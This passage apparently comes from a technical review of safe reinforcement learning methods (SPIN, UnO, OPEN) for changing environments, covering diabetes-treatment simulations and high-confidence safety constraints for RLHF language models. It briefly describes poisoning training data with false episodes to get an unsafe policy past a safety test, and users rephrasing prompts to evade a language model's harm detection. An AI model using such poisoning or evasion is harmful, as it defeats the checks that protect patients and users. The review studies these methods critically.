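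A smooth trend can also violate the assumption. SPIN uses a fixed number of waves however many episodes there are, so Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that the trend must have some overall structure, such as a repeating cycle. A patient's ageing does not repeat, and although a few long waves may fit a steady decline well for some years, the proof for unlimited data does not cover that case.

The proof also needs a small correction here. As printed, it uses the waves sin(2πnx) and cos(2πnx), where x is the episode number and n is a whole number. Since x is also a whole number, every sine is 0 and every cosine is 1, so the waves cannot follow any trend. Dividing x by a long fixed period solves this, but the trend then has to repeat after that period.

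Both simulations used repeating changes, which suit SPIN's waves best. The diabetes simulation is somewhat harder because the patient's traits affect blood sugar through complicated equations, so the resulting trend may not be a simple wave. Neither simulation tested SPIN on a steady decline or a sudden jump.

The strongest later criticism concerns SPIN's forecasting method, which came from an earlier algorithm, Prognosticator. In *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) argue that Prognosticator's estimates are noisy when the environment changes often, because each period then has little data, and that a curve based only on the period number predicts the future poorly. The second problem is worse for SPIN. Noise widens the margin of error and makes the test more cautious, but the wild bootstrap measures only past scatter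 around the fitted curve, so it cannot account for how far the true trend will later depart from that curve.

Their alternative gives extra weight to past data from times that resemble the target date, such as earlier Decembers when predicting how a policy will do next December. It also uses a model of rewards to correct for other differences. In tests on synthetic and real recommendation data, this was substantially more accurate than existing methods, including Prognosticator. But it handles only single decisions, not sequences, and it has no safety test. It also depends on effects that recur, so it would not solve the problem of ageing.

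SPIN's assumptions also rule out noise that carries over from day to day. For such cases, Chandak suggests autoregressive models, which predict each value partly from earlier values.

### A safe policy that gets worse

SPIN's guarantee is relative to the safe policy, so the new policy and the safe one may get worse together. In the diabetes simulation, the safe policy was close to the best choice in the first episode but could become outdated as the patient changed. A candidate could then pass by being less outdated. One remedy would be to also require the candidate's lower bound to exceed a fixed minimum. SPIN already calculates that bound, so the change would be simple, but the user would need to know what minimum is acceptable and what to do if neither policy reaches it.

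Tomashevskiy (2026) raises a related objection in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*. He lists SPIN among the foundations for safe learning in changing environments, but argues that such methods often keep the safety criterion fixed while conditions change. His system, LILAC+, forecasts conditions and adjusts the safety limits in advance. For example, a self-driving car might have to keep a greater distance when LILAC+ forecasts heavier traffic. The limits become stricter still if conditions seem likely to change faster than the car can adapt.

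In a simulation of cars merging onto a highway, LILAC+ had fewer safety violations than a system with fixed limits. However, LILAC+ read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, so the experiment did not test whether it could recognize a change from ordinary observations. LILAC+'s guarantee also depends on accurate forecasts and has no equivalent of SPIN's α.

### From simulations to patients

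Applying SPIN to real records adds two difficulties. Importance sampling needs the probability of each action taken, which a computer can store but a doctor's notes do not normally include. Chandak and colleagues warn that estimating these probabilities afterwards can bias the results and cause more failures than the user allowed. Even with the right probabilities, importance sampling can be so noisy that no candidate passes. The researchers suggest using existing, more precise estimators instead, but they did not test SPIN with them.

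All of SPIN's results come from simulations, and Chandak and colleagues write that "caution is warranted" in quoting them. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) found a specific reason for caution in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They tested eight algorithms for diabetes treatment on simulated patients from three age groups with three types of diabetes, and policies that met the safety requirements in training frequently broke them on new patients. They studied differences between patients, not changes from month to month, so their results do not test SPIN's forecasts. But a clinic that tuned SPIN on virtual patients and then used it on real ones would face both.

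Kwon and colleagues reduced the problem with a shield, a program that predicts the effect of each dose and blocks the ones that look unsafe. For two of the stronger algorithms, the shield increased the time patients' blood sugar stayed in the healthy range by 13 to 14 percent. A shield could in principle work alongside SPIN, since SPIN evaluates a policy by its average over a whole day and does not check individual doses.

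## Chandak's other papers and the assumptions his colleagues relaxed

SPIN lets a user constrain only average reward, and only when the system's own actions do not change the environment. Chandak's later papers with Thomas address these two limits separately. One paper, on generalizing to new environments, presents a Seldonian algorithm, but most do not. Some of the others bound the variance or the whole distribution of outcomes, and a safety test could use those bounds. Others evaluate policies in changing environments.

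### Environments outside the training set

*High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) presents algorithms that it describes as Seldonian. They train on one set of environments and give a probabilistic guarantee of safety, which can be defined in various ways, for other environments from the same distribution. In diabetes treatment, each environment might be one patient, so a clinic could train a policy on some patients and get a guarantee about a new patient from the same population.

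The environments differ, but the distribution that produces them stays fixed, so the guarantee would not cover a patient's ageing. It also would not cover a clinic that starts treating a different age group, which is the kind of change that broke many of the policies Kwon and colleagues tested.

Guarantees of this kind need data from many environments. A thousand days of data from one patient reveal little about how much patients vary. To be 95 percent confident that a policy is safe for at least 95 percent of patients, a user needs a test set of at least 59 patients, even if the policy is safe for every one of them, because 0.95⁵⁹ is the first power of 0.95 below 0.05.

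### Bounding the variance

Two insulin policies can have the same average performance even if one gives steady results and the other alternates between very good and very bad days. SPIN treats them as equal. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (Chandak, Shankar and Thomas, 2021) shows how to use data from one policy to bound the variance of another policy's return, which is the discounted sum of rewards in an episode.

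Ordinary importance sampling gets the average right but not the variance. Suppose every episode has a return of 1 whatever the policy does. The old policy chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, and the new one always takes the first action. The weights are then 2 and 0, and so are the weighted returns. Their average is 1, which is correct, but their variance is also 1, when the true variance is 0.

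Chandak and colleagues start instead from the formula

σ² = E[ρG²] − (E[ρG])²,

where G is the return and ρ is the weight of the whole episode. Squaring a noisy average gives a number that is too high on average, so they estimate E[ρG] separately on two halves of the data and multiply the results. This makes the estimate of the variance unbiased, although it can come out negative. To get an upper bound on the variance, they take an upper bound on the first term and subtract a lower bound on the second.

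Extreme weights make these bounds hard to calculate. If the old policy takes some actions with probability 0.1, the weight of a ten-step episode can reach 10¹⁰. With a range that wide, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 1.5 × 10²² episodes for a margin of 0.1 at α = 0.05. Chandak and colleagues therefore use an earlier bound by Thomas and two coauthors that cuts off the largest values. Cutting them off can only lower the average, so a lower bound stays valid. For an upper bound, they first shift the returns so that the extreme values are all negative.

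They tested the method over 100 trials in simulations that included diabetes treatment. The guaranteed bounds were conservative, while bootstrap bounds were tighter but only approximate.

### Bounding the whole distribution

Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, bound every feature of the returns at once. Their method, UnO, estimates the cumulative distribution function F(x), which is the probability that the return is x or less:

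F̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ ρᵢ · 1[Gᵢ ≤ x].

The last factor is 1 if episode i had a return of at most x and 0 otherwise, so the formula adds up the weights of those episodes. UnO then turns the estimate into bounds in three steps:

1. Choose several values of x and calculate a confidence interval for F at each, dividing α among them.
2. Fill the gaps. F never falls as x rises, so a lower limit at one point also holds at every higher x, and an upper limit also holds at every lower x. This produces a band that contains the whole true curve with a probability of at least 1 − α.
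3. For any quantity of interest, find the curve inside the band that gives the worst value.

As a made-up example, suppose returns lie between 0 and 100 and the band shows that at most 8 percent of episodes have a return of 20 or less. From this one fact, a user can conclude that:

- the average return is at least 0.92 × 20 = 18.4;
- the 10th percentile is at least 20;
- the average over the worst 10 percent of episodes is at least 4, because four fifths of them could have a return of 0 and the rest a return just above 20.

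The average return over the worst episodes is called conditional value at risk, a standard measure of tail risk. For an upper bound on the variance, UnO uses the curve within the band that spreads the returns most widely.

All these bounds come from the same band, so they hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α. A user could therefore limit both the variance and the tail risk without dividing α again between them.

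UnO could also give users more choice in what to measure. Its derivation requires only that each episode has a definite return, so a user could replace the return with, for example, the number of minutes of severe low blood sugar, and then limit the average over the worst 5 percent of days. SPIN and the original insulin study both constrain averages over all days, which can be acceptable even when a few days are terrible.

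Chandak and colleagues compared UnO with the earlier variance bound at α = 0.05, using 30 trials. UnO often needed about a tenth of the data. To make the comparison fair, they gave each specialized bound a quarter of α, because UnO's bounds on four quantities hold simultaneously. The smaller α can explain only part of the difference. Under Hoeffding's inequality, for instance, cutting α from 0.05 to 0.0125 increases the data needed by about 46 percent.

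UnO can also cover two kinds of change. If the user knows that F will differ by at most ε at every point in a new setting, UnO widens the band by ε. In the example above, an ε of 0.05 raises the limit from 8 percent to 13 percent, so the user can no longer conclude that the 10th percentile is at least 20. It is difficult to know ε in advance.

For gradual change, UnO forecasts F at each chosen point using the same wild bootstrap as SPIN. Chandak and colleagues tested this on a simulated recommender, using data from 1,000 episodes of random recommendations to evaluate a near-optimal policy in episode 1,001. When users' interests changed, the forecast band was more accurate than the band that assumed a fixed environment, which often missed the true curve, but the forecast band was needlessly wide when nothing changed. The plots do not show how often the bands fail, so they do not establish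 that the failure rate stays below 5 percent.

The forecast also needs a stronger assumption than SPIN's. Every point of the distribution must follow a smooth trend, whereas SPIN requires this only of the average.

UnO evaluates a policy it is given, so it is not a Seldonian algorithm. To build one from it, a designer would have to add a search for candidate policies and test each proposed candidate on separate data. Chandak and colleagues leave policy improvement to future work. In a fixed environment, UnO's main bounds do not rely on an approximation, so the resulting algorithm could be strictly Seldonian rather than quasi-Seldonian. Long episodes would be a problem because the variance of UnO's estimates can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

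### Changes that the policy itself causes

The restriction to passive non-stationarity is harder to remove. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023), Chandak, Shankar and colleagues give the example of a robot that does a daily task by walking, for a reward of 8, or running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors, which lowers the rewards for both on later days. Running is better on any given day, so a method that attributes the wear to outside causes will choose it every day. If each run cut later rewards by 1 percent, a robot that always ran would be earning less than 8 a day after 23 runs, while one that always walked would still be earning 8.

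Chandak and colleagues' method, OPEN, forecasts a policy's performance when the environment reacts to what the system does. It assumes that the environment can change but that the way it changes is fixed, which they call "higher-order stationarity". Given how well a policy would perform today and which policy is actually in use, the probabilities for the first policy's performance tomorrow must be the same in week 1 as in week 50.

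OPEN uses importance sampling to answer two questions about the past:

1. How would the new policy have performed in episode i? This is the same kind of estimate as in SPIN, Ĵᵢ.
2. How would it have performed in episode i + 1 if it had also been in use in episode i? To answer this, OPEN multiplies Ĵᵢ₊₁ by ρᵢ, the weight of episode i.

If the robot mostly ran while collecting the data, the running makes the estimates for walking get worse from day to day. Multiplying by ρᵢ gives more weight to the days after the robot happened to walk, which shows how walking affects the next day.

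The next step is to fit a relationship between performance in one episode and the next. Ordinary regression gives the wrong answer here because its input, Ĵᵢ, is itself a noisy estimate, and noise in the input pulls the slope toward zero. For a straight line through the origin, the slope shrinks by a factor of

S / (S + N),

where S is the average squared performance and N is the average squared noise. If a policy really keeps 99 percent of its performance from one episode to the next, and N equals S, the regression finds 49.5 percent. The forecast would then collapse within a few episodes. Collecting more data doesn't help, since S and N both stay the same.

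OPEN corrects this with instrumental-variable regression, a method from causal inference. It requires an "instrument", a quantity related to the true input but not to the noise in it. The basic version of OPEN uses the previous episode's estimate, Ĵᵢ₋₁, as the instrument. It predicts Ĵᵢ from Ĵᵢ₋₁, which filters out much of the noise in Ĵᵢ, and uses the prediction as the input for the main regression. Chandak and colleagues prove that the result approaches the true relationship as the data grow, if both regressions are linear. Their proof covers forecasts from one past episode, while the experiments in Chandak's thesis use 300.

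Those experiments cover four simulations: the robot, a car whose engine weakens with hard driving, diabetes treatment, and air ambulances in a conflict zone. The ambulance simulation includes both kinds of change, because emergencies become more or less frequent for outside reasons and frequent use slows the ambulances. Each method used 2,000 past episodes to forecast the next 200. To find the correct answer, Chandak copied the simulated environment at the end of the data and averaged the results of 30 possible futures.

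Over 30 trials per setting, a method that ignores change became more biased as the environment changed faster. A version of Prognosticator, the source of SPIN's forecasting method, did better, and OPEN generally had the lowest bias and mean squared error. But when change was fast, OPEN's forecasts sometimes varied enough to raise its error. The bias for each setting is a single figure calculated from all 30 trials, so it doesn't show how much chance affected the result.

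OPEN also beat Prognosticator in the diabetes simulation, where all the change is external. Chandak and colleagues attribute this to Prognosticator's sensitivity to the number of waves in its curve. SPIN uses the same kind of curve, which is another reason to doubt its forecasts.

In the diabetes simulation, Chandak and colleagues varied only the patient's bodily traits, on a schedule that did not depend on treatment. So the simulation did not test OPEN on the problem Chandak raised about the insulin study, where one day's injections affect the next morning's blood sugar.

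OPEN provides a single estimate with no confidence bound, and Chandak and colleagues write that using it as it stands in safety-critical settings would be "irresponsible". A user whose environment reacts to the policy must choose between a bound that wrongly assumes a fixed environment and a forecast with no bound. SPIN's wild bootstrap cannot directly supply the missing bound, because its proof requires independent episodes and here each episode depends on the one before.

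*Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* (Liu, Chandak, Thomas and White, 2023) addresses a different problem, which is that old data can reduce noise but describe an environment that has since changed. Its method uses the old data to help predict rewards and recent data to correct the predictions. Unlike OPEN, the method gives a confidence interval, which is valid for large samples, so it could contribute to a safety test. It does not choose a policy, so it is not Seldonian either.

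### Assumptions that colleagues relaxed

Other members of the program extended the framework without Chandak. Giguere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, consider a model used in a population whose group proportions differ from those in the training data, such as one with a higher proportion of women. Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, constrain effects that appear only later. For example, a loan might seem to benefit a borrower at first but leave them worse off a few years later. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Ozisik and Thomas examine attackers who add false episodes to the data. This is a serious threat because importance sampling can give a few false episodes enough weight to get a bad policy through the safety test.

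| Work | What the guarantee allows for | What must still hold |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN | Performance that changes over time | The trend is smooth and only outside causes drive it |
| Kostas and colleagues | Environments not seen in training | They come from the same distribution |
| Giguere and colleagues | New proportions of each group | People within each group stay the same, and the user knows the new proportions or their range |
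| Weber and colleagues | Harm that appears later | Past records include the later outcomes |
| Ozisik and Thomas | False episodes in the data | The user knows a limit on their number |

These extensions would not replace SPIN, because they solve different problems. Giguere and colleagues handle a single change from one population to another, and their method requires a rough description of the new population. SPIN is meant to infer from the data where a continuing change is heading. Weber and colleagues let users set more kinds of constraints, but a loan model would still depend on the link between loans and later outcomes staying the same.

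### Language models

In 2025, Yaswanth Chittepu, Blossom Metevier, Thomas and three coauthors brought the framework to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Chandak is not among them. People compare pairs of responses, and the researchers use these comparisons to train a reward model that scores helpfulness and a cost model that scores harm. The behavioral constraint is

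g = E[C(x, y)] − τ,

where C is the cost of response y to prompt x and τ is the highest average cost the user will accept.

The algorithm trains the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the cost below τ. It then checks the trained model on held-out prompts with Student's t-test, which makes the algorithm quasi-Seldonian in the program's terms.

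Chittepu and colleagues compared their method with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that has a similar constraint but no safety test, using language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged the new method's responses less harmful in 46 percent of cases and more harmful in 29 percent, with ties in the rest. It judged them more helpful in 55 percent of cases and less helpful in 30 percent.

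The direct evidence for the guarantee is weaker. With α = 0.1, the algorithm returned no unsafe model in 30 trials. If the trials were independent, this would put the true failure rate below about 9.5 percent, just under the 10 percent limit. But the researchers created the training sets by resampling the same data, so the trials are less informative than 30 trials on fresh data sets would be. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment didn't show whether the test would stop an unsafe model.

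The constraint also depends on the cost model, which may misjudge harm. The cost model learns from the difference between the costs of two responses, so adding the same number to every cost would fit people's comparisons equally well. Safe RLHF adds training terms that raise the costs of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones, which helps make zero the boundary between the two. Chittepu and colleagues removed those terms but still used τ = 0 as the threshold in their 30 trials, so an average cost below zero does not by itself mean that a model is harmless. Because the constraint limits an average, a model that passes can also still give some very harmful responses.

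The model itself could also violate the guarantee's assumption that prompts stay the same. The researchers point out that users may rephrase their requests to evade detection, which could make harmful prompts more common. In Chandak's terms, this is active non-stationarity, because users would be reacting to the model's earlier refusals. Neither SPIN nor OPEN could provide a safety test for it.
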